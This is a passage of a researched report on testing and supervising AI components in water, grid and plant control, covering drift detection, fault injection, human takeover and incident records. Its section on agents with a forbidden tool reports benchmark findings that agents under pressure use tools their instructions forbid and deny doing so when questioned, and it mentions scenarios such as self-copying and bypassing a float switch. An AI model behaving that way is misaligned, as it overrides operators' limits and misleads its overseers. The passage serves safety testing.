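It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the error the operator is willing to ignore each time. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long run of good readings from pushing S below zero and delaying a later alarm. Machine-learning researchers often use a mathematically equivalent version, the Page–Hinkley test, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains.

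At the reservoir, the monitor can estimate the water level by starting from a gauge reading, adding the metered inflow and subtracting the metered outflow. The error is this estimate minus the sensor's reading. Let k be 1 cm and h be 10 cm, with one comparison a day and no noise. If the sensor's reading falls another centimetre below the true level each day, S changes as follows.

| Day | Error (cm) | S (cm) |
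|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 |

On day 5, S equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the alarm does not sound until day 6. The sensor is then off by 6 cm, within the 13 cm that the high-level alarm leaves for sensor error. If the drift is only 0.1 cm a day, S stays at zero for ten days and the alarm sounds on day 24, when the error is 2.4 cm.

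If the monitor keeps updating its baseline by subtracting the average error of the previous seven days, a steady drift of 0.1 cm a day goes undetected. The average equals the error four days ago, so the difference is only 0.4 cm. This is below k, so S stays at zero, and the drift uses up the margin in about 133 days without an alarm.

A quick test would not expose this flaw, because at a drift of 1 cm a day the re-learning monitor alarms on day 7, only one day after the fixed one. But it cannot detect drift slower than 0.25 cm a day, because four days of that drift add up to less than k. A drift test therefore has to include a slow case, which an engineer can replay at high speed instead of waiting four months.

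The assumption of no noise overstates the accuracy of the flow meters. If they disagree by 1% at a flow of 300 m³ an hour, the estimate drifts up or down by 72 m³ a day, or 14 cm of water. This would set off the alarm on the first day even if the level sensor were working correctly. The operator would do better to use the same CUSUM arithmetic to compare the sensor with a second level sensor of a different type, whose errors do not add up from day to day.

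### What injected faults have revealed

A control loop can hide a fault in its own sensor, as in the thermostat example, because the controller keeps bringing the false reading back to the setpoint. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) studied this with simulated data from two kinds of air-conditioning equipment. The data included fixed errors of 2 and 4 °C in either direction. A standard physical check on how air streams mix was no better than chance at detecting the errors in supply air temperature.

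The fault did show in the relationship between sensors. Chahine and Noura trained a model to predict each temperature from the other measurements, and flagged a day when its average prediction error was unusually large. In the larger unit, this caught 83.3% of days with a sensor error of +2 °C and 98.3% of days with +4 °C, with no false alarms on fault-free days. They did not test gradual drift or report how soon the method would catch a fault after it began. They also found that four files in the public data set, which were supposed to contain faults in the outdoor temperature sensor, were copies of the fault-free file. A tester who missed this would have recorded four harmless faults, so it is worth checking that the data contain the intended fault.

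Other experiments measure the fault's physical effect. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones of a building for 30 days. He compared a simple controller, which increased ventilation when the measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million, with a controller that used the true level. With ordinary sensor errors, their decisions differed 2.59% of the time. Multiplying the sensor drift by eight raised this to 7.00%, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

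That result is reassuring for this building but does not apply to the reservoir. The simulated drift moved up and down, so needless ventilation roughly balanced missed ventilation. Saad Saoud notes that a persistent error could do more damage, but did not test one. A level sensor that gathers dirt errs in the same direction every day, and the pumps keep adding water.

Taking the median of the last three valid readings also unexpectedly raised disagreement under ordinary conditions from 2.59% to 6.31%, because the filter delayed the controller's response. A learned model that is insensitive to noise can have a similar weakness when used as a monitor. The building model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reliably detected a degraded sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0 °C, because smaller disturbances hardly affected its predictions.

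In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five anomaly detectors on recordings from SWaT, WADI and HAI. They set an alarm threshold that 1% of normal training readings would exceed. On the later SWaT recording, four of the detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, too many for any control room to leave the alarm on. Normal readings no longer matched the patterns the detectors had learned in training, but the recording is not enough to establish why.

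Updating detectors on recent data to redefine normal behaviour improved some and made others much worse. Shi and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a random attack reading as more anomalous than a random normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On WADI, updating on the preceding 12 hours of data raised the scores of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, it lowered the score of the one detector that had been working well from 0.887 to 0.518. One of the SWaT attacks lasts ten hours, long enough for a detector updated on 12 hours of data to learn it as normal. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent helped only in some cases.

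The best policy was to update only where errors had stayed high for most of the recording. It scored 0.809 on average, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. But Shi and colleagues decided where to update after seeing the whole recording, which an operator cannot see in advance.

Ali and colleagues protect their temperature forecaster, which learns every five minutes, by capping how far one corrupt reading can shift the model. The cap works against a spike, but a steady drift can still shift the model 288 times a day, staying within the cap each time. The software therefore still needs a comparison with a reference it has not learned from.

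Every detector trades speed against false alarms. In tests on a wireless network, *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) varied the CUSUM threshold and the waiting time after each alarm. The strictest settings cut false alarms from an average of 8.8 to 0.9, while the mean delay across all settings ranged from 400 to 700 samples. At one sample a minute, that is about 7 to 12 hours, which is too slow for a reservoir that can overflow in an hour.

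Mean detection delay can also make a strict detector look better than it is. *KAISEN* (2026), which injected drift into models of patients' medical risk, points out that the average excludes drifts the detector misses. A test report should therefore give the number of faults missed, the delay for those caught, and the number of false alarms over a stated period of normal running.

### When demand leaves its usual pattern

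A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will use. Conventional models rely on years of past demand curves, which suddenly stopped applying in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns kept employees at home and closed factories. Sylvain Clermont, who led a case study of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, told Verdict that grid operators had no similar event to work from. A learned model would have had the same gap in its training data. Its sensors could all have been accurate, in which case the fault tests described above would have found nothing wrong.

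Hydro-Québec began using neural networks in production to forecast load in October 2023. AI is now its main forecasting model, and the older models still run beside it. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, one of the older models predicted a dip in demand that never came, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 MW. The AI model forecast the day correctly. Clermont says that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day, but that the older models' bad days are becoming worse and more frequent.

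This example covers one well-chosen day and shows a bad error by the old model rather than the AI's worst. Verdict gives no average error for either model. Running both is still an easy safeguard, because a large disagreement prompts someone to check. But it gives no warning if both models learned from the same history and make the same mistake, as they might have during a lockdown. Clermont expects Hydro-Québec to drop the old model once it trusts the new one, which would end the comparison.

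A forecaster's worst error can be far larger than its average error. Over eighteen months, the hotel forecaster that Ali and colleagues built had average errors of 0.16 to 0.45 °C, depending on the type of unit, but after one sudden spike in the readings its next forecast was wrong by 6.5 °C. Their model of a second hotel's daily energy use came within 0.07% of the metered total over one 46-day period, because overestimates on some days cancelled underestimates on others. Across the periods they tested, its typical error on a single day was between 8.6% and 13.1%.

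The same model's predictions were biased when demand itself changed. In December 2025 the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier at the same peak heat and humidity. Over a 43-day period affected by this shift, the bias was 7.85%, beyond the 5% limit the model's designers had set. Retraining on a longer history cut the error in the total for another test period from 6.05% to 1.38%, but the typical daily error fell only from 8.56% to 6.49%.

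Average forecast error is almost useless for worst-case analysis. If the reservoir's demand forecast is too low by 300 m³ an hour for ten hours, the annual average error rises by only 0.34 m³ an hour. During those ten hours, pumps that followed the forecast would let the level fall by 0.6 m an hour, and a reservoir at 4.0 m would reach its emergency reserve after five hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of research, finds that studies rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the results of using it. The test therefore has to include how the pumps respond to the forecast.

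Halving the demand signal at the morning peak is a simple test of this kind. The town draws 500 m³ an hour and the component pumps 250, so the level falls by half a metre an hour. Starting from 3.0 m, the low alarm at 1.8 m sounds after 2 hours 24 minutes. The operator takes 40 minutes to respond, and by then the level is 1.47 m, safely above the reserve. If the level sensor also reads half a metre too high, the alarm sounds at a true level of 1.3 m and the water falls to 0.97 m. Neither fault alone breaches the boundary, so the tester has to inject them together to produce a breach.

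Data centres add a kind of demand with little history. Verdict reports that grid operators find the power use of AI training hard to predict. ERCOT now forecasts large flexible loads (big customers that can quickly change how much power they draw) separately from other demand, for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. It runs an additional learned model for some extreme weather. Separate forecasts allow separate tests, such as a test of a mild day on which one very large customer disconnects.

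### Forecasts that change the demand

A demand forecast can change the demand it predicts. In Texas, large customers' transmission charges depend partly on how much power they draw at the grid's peak in each of four summer months. Many cut back when they expect a peak, which may shrink the peak or move it to another hour. ERCOT lists this behaviour and customers' reactions to prices among the things machine learning could help it predict.

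The effect can be worked out for a small invented grid. Demand would be 100 MW if nobody reacted. Customers see the forecast F, and once it exceeds 90 MW they cut c MW for every megawatt above that:

demand = 100 − c × (F − 90)

Suppose the model simply predicts that each day will repeat the day before. The outcome depends on how strongly customers react.

| Day | Forecast, c = 0.5 | Demand | Forecast, c = 1.5 | Demand |
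|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 85 |
| 2 | 95 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 100 | 85 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 85 | 100 |

If customers react only weakly to the forecast, forecast and demand settle at about 96.7 MW. If they react strongly, forecast and demand keep alternating, and every other day the operator prepares for 85 MW but has to supply 100 MW, even though the model learns from accurate data each time. A forecast of 94 MW would match demand even with the strong reaction, but the model can find it only by taking the customers' response into account.

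Replay cannot reveal this problem, because the recorded customers were responding to an older forecast. The simulator must include customers who respond to the forecast, and the tester should vary how strongly and how quickly they do so. How their demand returns afterwards also matters. In December 2025 the British grid company National Grid and the firm Emerald AI tested software that adjusts a data centre's work to conditions on the grid. Emerald AI told Verdict that it brings the load back over a defined period to avoid "snapback", in which demand returns too abruptly for the grid.

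### Agents with a forbidden tool

Some newer components are built around a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Such an agent may read every sensor correctly and still do something its instructions forbid. Testers can check for this by making the permitted tool fail, which is the equivalent of injecting a sensor fault.

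*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 979 simulated situations. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it. Its instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, with a message making clear that the agent had not caused it. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Up to twelve messages then added pressure, for instance through tighter deadlines, financial losses or orders from more senior people.

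| Condition | Average share of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| No added pressure | 18.6% |
| Full pressure, tool name suggests harm | 46.9% |
| Full pressure, tool name sounds harmless | 64.2% |

The models varied widely in how often they used the forbidden tool. Under full pressure, and when the tool had a harmful-sounding name, OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5% of runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Giving the tool a harmless name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warning in the model's instructions stayed the same. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models almost always said no, so a questionnaire about the rules would not have revealed the problem.

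These figures may not hold for current models, since all twelve models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The scenarios involved cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems copying themselves rather than pump control. A run of up to 156 turns counted as a failure if the agent used the forbidden tool even once, so the percentages are failure rates per run, not per decision. The design is still easy to adapt to the reservoir. The tool for changing the pump schedule would keep timing out, while another tool, named "maintenance mode", would bypass the float switch.

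Later tests suggest also measuring behaviour over longer runs and checking for omitted actions. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) put agents in charge of simulated economic decisions for up to 30 periods. Every model tested broke at least one constraint, and some agents that would have passed a short acceptance test began to break a rule they had obeyed as their performance targets rose. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that in 52% to 57% of stronger models' failures, the model left out a tool call that the task required. At a plant, this might mean adjusting the pumps without first checking the gauge, which a tester who looks only for forbidden actions would miss.

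Agents that advise plant operators need a slightly different test. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides one for process plants, with a chemical reactor and a distillation column as the first two cases. It scores the diagnosis separately from the proposed action, since an agent can correctly diagnose a loss of cooling and then recommend an action it has no authority to take. Checking a reading, holding steady or calling a person can all count as correct. An action that fails any safety check gets no overall score, so good marks elsewhere cannot compensate, whereas on the Cognito worksheet they can. Misra and colleagues stress that passing does not amount to permission to deploy.

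*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes separating an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions, to shield the execution from pressure. For a plant, a simpler precaution is Koelemij's rule that AI should have no permission to bypass safeguards such as the float switch. The test then has to confirm that the agent lacks this permission, including through any other software it can reach.

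### Faults that nobody injected

If a component fails in none of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Both figures apply only to conditions like those in the runs. For example, a simulator that lets water leave the reservoir only through customers' taps cannot produce a burst main, however many times it is run.

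Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to test one by one. Twenty faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before anyone varies their size or timing. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes an automated search for changes in a system, such as sensor errors, that make a learned controller break its specification. The search is far more efficient than random trials, but an engineer still chooses which quantities may change, and some have had little attention. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes, for example, that few researchers have studied how controllers that learn by trial and error respond to faults deliberately induced in the computer hardware.

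A simulator can also be free of programming errors and still misrepresent the plant. Saad Saoud's software passed eleven automated checks confirming that it worked as intended. In the basic version of the model, carbon dioxide sometimes exceeded 8,000 parts per million, but Saad Saoud does not claim that a real building would behave that way. The operator has to compare the simulator with measurements from the plant, and these are scarcest for the extreme conditions that matter most.

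Shadow running can supply some of the missing cases. At the hotel, switched-off fans turned up within weeks, although nobody had injected them into the data. The operator can turn each such surprise into a new replay test and repeat it whenever the vendor updates the model. Rare events may still not occur during a few months of shadow running, which is another reason to keep the float switch.

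## How deployed AI is bounded, and whether staff can take over

Some operators already let AI run equipment every day. Two of the better-documented cases are the cooling of Google's data centres and a distillation tower at a Japanese chemical plant. In both, engineers set limits on the AI component and gave staff a way to switch it off. The limits are fairly easy to examine on paper, but it is much harder to establish whether staff could run the process without the AI at short notice, years after they last did so.

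### Two controllers with direct authority

From 2016, Google's AI system for cooling data centres recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Two years later Google gave it direct control, as Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the cloud-based software takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints, and a control system on site checks the settings before applying them.

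The Japanese tower purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at an ENEOS Materials plant formerly owned by JSR. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Conventional automation had not solved the problem. In January 2022 a controller from the automation company Yokogawa took over both valves. It had learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the controller had run for 35 days, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after almost a year of tests.

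| | Google data-centre cooling, 2018 | ENEOS distillation tower, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Changes cooling settings every five minutes | Sets two valves |
| Limits | Safety constraints that operators define, with a second set on site | Rule-based limits, plus the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Who can disconnect it | Data-centre operators at any time; the software also does so if it breaks a constraint | Plant operators |
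| Fallback state | Conventional on-site rules | The conventional control system, with operators setting the two valves |
| Reported result | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling than before | About 40% less steam than under manual control |

(An interlock is a mechanism that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold.)

Google's on-site check still works if the cloud software is faulty or the connection corrupts a command. It is less clear whether the check protects against a bad sensor, because Gamble and Gao do not say whether it uses its own instruments. If a temperature sensor read 3 °C low and both checks relied on it, both could approve too little cooling. Google also discards actions in which the model has low confidence, which helps with unusual inputs but not necessarily with a false reading inside the normal range.

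Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would let the system issue commands that the earlier worst-case analysis had ruled out, so worst-case analysis would have to be part of each decision to widen the range.

Before letting the AI model control the valves, ENEOS and Yokogawa checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred, and then against live data. If they could not explain its behaviour, they trained it further. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Independent limits rest on the same principle,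 although it is unclear from the published accounts which of the interlocks have their own sensors.

### What the reported savings measure

Google's 30% figure compares the cooling plant's performance under the system with its past performance. The improvement was 12% when autonomous control began and grew to about 30% over nine months. A comparison with the past can also reflect changes in weather, workload or equipment. The ENEOS figure has the same weakness, since it compares steam use with operators' earlier use.

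In later work with Trane Technologies, a building-management systems provider, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used a stronger method: A/B tests, which compare AI control with conventional control on the same plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one site was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These buildings differed from Google's data centres, so the smaller savings do not prove that the earlier figure was too high. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

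The survey also describes two kinds of constraint on the Trane controllers. The software can guarantee a limit on its own actions, such as a minimum water temperature setting, but it can only predict whether a future sensor reading, such as the temperature in a clinic an hour from now, will stay within a limit. The cap on the reservoir's pumps and the limit on its water level differ in the same way.

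None of these savings measures safety. Knowing how often the on-site system rejected a command, how often the software switched to its fallback, and what had gone wrong each time would be more useful for a worst-case analysis. Gamble and Gao do not give those numbers. Control Global reports that the ENEOS controller ran its first 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product, and then more than four years without problems related to the model. It does not report how often the rule-based limits corrected a command. The controller could have had the same record even if they corrected it often, but its performance would then have depended far more on the limits being right.

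### Grid tools that advise

Power grid operators have mostly given AI less authority. In Texas, ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and its staff use the forecasts to analyse problems in the electricity market. In August 2025, a machine-learning tool for finding false market prices was still in development, and fixed rules were used instead. ERCOT lists several obstacles to wider use: much of its data is incomplete or hard to access, few of its staff are ready to build such tools, and experts hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot interpret.

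The Dutch grid operator TenneT's GridOptions tool suggests ways to reroute power around overloaded lines. Operators choose among its plans and keep full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans of this kind could cut line congestion by 10% to 20%. The tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but next-day planning. This delay makes it safer, because staff have hours to examine a plan before anyone carries it out.

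Newer control-room tools include a language model. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, demonstrated one in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). Operators ask it questions about grid alarms in plain English. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates invented answers, but it presented no measurements. The first version explained alarms on a single substation. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions, so it ranks higher on Koelemij's scale of authority, but it still cannot operate a switch.

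Kroposki describes a similar project at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. The assistant is meant for emergencies, when a control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour. In the example, it reads the alarms, runs simulations and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the output of the generators. Kroposki leaves open how to validate such an assistant.

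An operator who answers yes to that question formally makes the decision, but the assistant has already selected the alarms, run the simulation and framed the choice. With an alarm every few seconds, the operator has no time to repeat any of those steps.

### When staff accept the advice

How much protection human review gives depends on how many recommendations staff actually examine. Suppose the town's pump scheduler only advised staff, making one recommendation an hour, and that one in 1,000 would do harm if followed. That is about nine harmful recommendations a year. An operator who examines every recommendation and spots nine in ten of the harmful ones lets about one a year through. An operator who examines only every tenth recommendation, equally well, and accepts the rest lets about eight through.

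Even a careful operator needs information from a source the AI component doesn't use in order to catch bad advice. If a level sensor drifts, the operator and the component both get the same wrong reading, so the component's advice looks sensible until someone checks the painted gauge.

Thorough review is also tiring. Google's operators said that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the savings without them. That request led to direct control. Other operators may instead start accepting every recommendation. This is worse for safety than direct control, because the component is then effectively a controller without the limits that engineers would have built around one.

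ENEOS could have measured this during the six months when the model advised its operators. If the operators still made one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. The published accounts do not give the number rejected or the reasons. A rejection rate that fell towards zero could mean that the model had improved or that the operators had stopped checking.

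*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* suggests two additions to GridOptions that might keep staff attentive: an alert when the tool recommends something it has never recommended before, and questions about whether a recommendation fits what the operator knows. A more direct test would be to insert occasional wrong recommendations, block them from taking effect, and count how many the staff reject.

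### The override and the person who uses it

Most plans end with a human override. Gartner's Wam Voster argues that people must be able to intervene because even a model's developers cannot always predict how a small configuration change will affect its behaviour. Unlike other safeguards, an override doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a failure. A float switch protects against one hazard, while disconnecting the pump scheduler stops it whether the cause is a misplaced decimal or something nobody has imagined.

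A person has to decide to stop the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, ENEOS staff recall that they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it and go back to normal operation. One of them remembers several phone calls during the 35-day test from operators asking whether it was all right to stop it, because the controller was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. Nothing went wrong, and the operators later became comfortable with it.

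The calls are still a useful warning, because the operators asked for permission even though they had a way to stop the AI, and they could not tell an unfamiliar good move from a bad one. If the AI had been wrong, the calls would have delayed the response. Written instructions can reduce that delay by stating that an operator may disconnect the component first and justify it afterwards.

The classic argument against relying on the human is older than any of these systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She gave several reasons why people do this badly:

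- Even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
- Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls.
- Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, as the pump scheduler does with the burst main.
- A person who takes over needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

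These difficulties compound because operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal running. As automation improves, operators get less practice and the cases left to them get harder.

Bainbridge's argument applies closely to the ENEOS tower. In 2022 the plant's operators were ideal reserve staff because they had been setting those valves by hand several times an hour. After more than four years of autonomous control, a recent recruit may never have done it. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. An hour of manual control in each eight-hour shift would cut the steam saving by about an eighth, from 40% to 35%. Where manual control is too expensive or risky, she recommended practice on a simulator, and ENEOS already has the one on which Yokogawa trained the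 controller.

### How long a takeover takes

Experiments in aviation and driving partly support Bainbridge. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

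If the same holds at the reservoir, operators will remember how to start a pump but may struggle to tell a burst main from high demand. A drill that only tests whether they can operate the controls would miss this. A better drill would give the crew puzzling readings and let them work out what to do.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeover times in a driving simulator in 2017. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 miles an hour in an automated car, sometimes while reading, until the car signalled them to take the wheel in a non-emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading made the times longer and more variable. At that speed, the fastest driver covered about 60 metres before taking control and the slowest about 800.

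A safety margin has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. The town's 40-minute response time protects the emergency reserve only if it is close to the slowest response. If staff usually need 40 minutes but sometimes 80, the level can fall from the 1.8 m alarm to 0.47 m before their action takes effect.

Neither experiment took place in a plant control room, where events are often slower and one person may watch dozens of loops. The drivers also received a request to take over. A silent failure produces no such request, so staff could take much longer to notice it than to respond. Each operating company therefore has to measure its own staff's response time, preferably in unannounced drills on the night shift.

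### Could the plant run by hand?

Disconnecting the AI takes a moment, but staff may then have to run the process for days. SANS (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity training, asked about a harder version of this in its annual survey of industrial control systems. It surveyed 696 practitioners, and one question was whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports the answers:

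| Answer | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The remaining 11% or so gave some other answer. SANS also asked a separate group of senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected it to run on manual controls for a time.

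Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, is cautious about this contrast because the two groups answered different questions and SANS does not disclose how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The answers are also self-assessments, so some of the 15% may be wrong about their plants.

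The question is too severe in one way, because losing the whole control system is much worse than losing one AI component. A water company that could not survive without its control system might easily manage without the AI component by running its pumps on a fixed schedule. The 40% who did not know are more worrying, since anyone who had tried manual operation would have an answer. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. When companies rehearse an incident, 58% of programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend, while 83% require office IT security staff.

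Other SANS surveys give higher figures. In a survey of water facilities, SANS found that 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for reduced or manual running. Both figures are consistent with the 15%, because a plant can have a plan and pass a short test without being able to keep going for two days. Water is also easier to manage by hand than many chemical processes, since a reservoir gives staff time.

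Whether staff can take over often depends on having enough trained people. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, two days of manual control at the ENEOS tower would take 192 rounds of adjustments at two valves. That would fill six eight-hour shifts, each needing someone who knows how to do the work. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A fallback plan should therefore name enough people to cover every shift and record when each last ran the process by hand.

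Surveys that ask specifically about AI are weaker. In *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*, Perfettibile states that only 9% of energy organisations attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses and that 14% have an incident plan specific to AI. The figures come from Kiteworks, a data-security vendor that employs Perfettibile, and the article does not give the number of respondents. It also does not report how many operators have a list of their AI components or can disconnect each one. The next survey would do better to ask about these, and an inspector could check the answers by asking to see the list and watching someone disconnect a component.

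### What years without a failure can establish

A long record of safe operation is the evidence that operators most like to cite. The calculation behind the 3% bound for 100 test runs without a failure also shows how much such a record proves. Suppose a component has a probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

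p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. The same reasoning works for time, with *n* as the number of days or years.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 20 takeover drills | About 15% of drills |
| 35 days of operation | About one failure every 12 days |
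| 4 years of operation | About one failure every 16 months |
| 300 years of operation | One failure every 100 years |

Four years without a problem at ENEOS is good evidence that the controller copes with normal operation. But for a failure that could kill someone, an operator would want a rate far below one every 16 months. No plant will run for 300 years to demonstrate such a rate, so the evidence has to come from the independent limits.

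Counting in smaller units does not help. The first 35 days contain 3,360 periods of 15 minutes, so the bound is about 0.09% per period. A year has 35,040 such periods, so the bound still allows 31 failures a year, or one every 12 days. Neighbouring periods are also not independent, since the weather and the state of the tower hardly change between them.

The calculation also assumes that conditions and the model stay the same. Yokogawa's accounts do not make it entirely clear whether the model changed. Its 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown, but its later interview with ENEOS staff describes a new version that started in April 2022 after scheduled maintenance. These may be different shutdowns. If the model changed, the first 35 days are part of the old version's record, and the staff have been working on yet another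 version.

The controller's operating record may also leave out rare conditions. The controller has worked through a wide seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C, but a storm that strikes on average once in ten years has about a two-in-three chance of not occurring in any given four-year period. A clean record from a period without such a storm would not show how the controller behaves in one.

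The public cases are also a selected group. Gamble and Gao wrote about their own employer's system, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. ENEOS chose its tower partly because it had useful data and a clear control problem, which is sound engineering but makes success more likely than at an average plant. Suppose 20 plants tried a controller that had an even chance of getting through its first year without trouble. About ten would have a success to announce, but the rest would have little reason to publish, so a reader would see only the successes.

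Operators could learn more by pooling their records, including the bad ones. A hundred similar plants would accumulate 300 plant-years of operation in three years. The resulting bound would hold only if the plants' failures were independent, but plants that receive the same model update could all fail on the same day.

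## What incident reports show the analysis missed

A detailed public report of a failure reveals more about what a plant's engineers overlooked than years without trouble do, because anyone can compare what went wrong with what an analyst could have written beforehand. The three best-documented cases here come from a trading firm, an internet company and a fleet of driverless taxis. As of early December 2026, there was no comparably detailed public account of an AI component misreading demand or telemetry in a power grid, water works or factory.

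### Knight Capital: a runaway with no automatic stop

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The software contained no learned model, but the case is a clear example of runaway. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

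Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed a new program on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new program used the same on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg, so on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

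| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins sending orders without end |
| At the opening | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account |
| During the search for the cause | Staff remove the new program from the seven correct servers, which then start Power Peg too |
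| About 45 minutes after the opening | Knight stops sending the orders |

Knight's router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders because another part of the system had registered that the orders were filled, but that message never reached the router.

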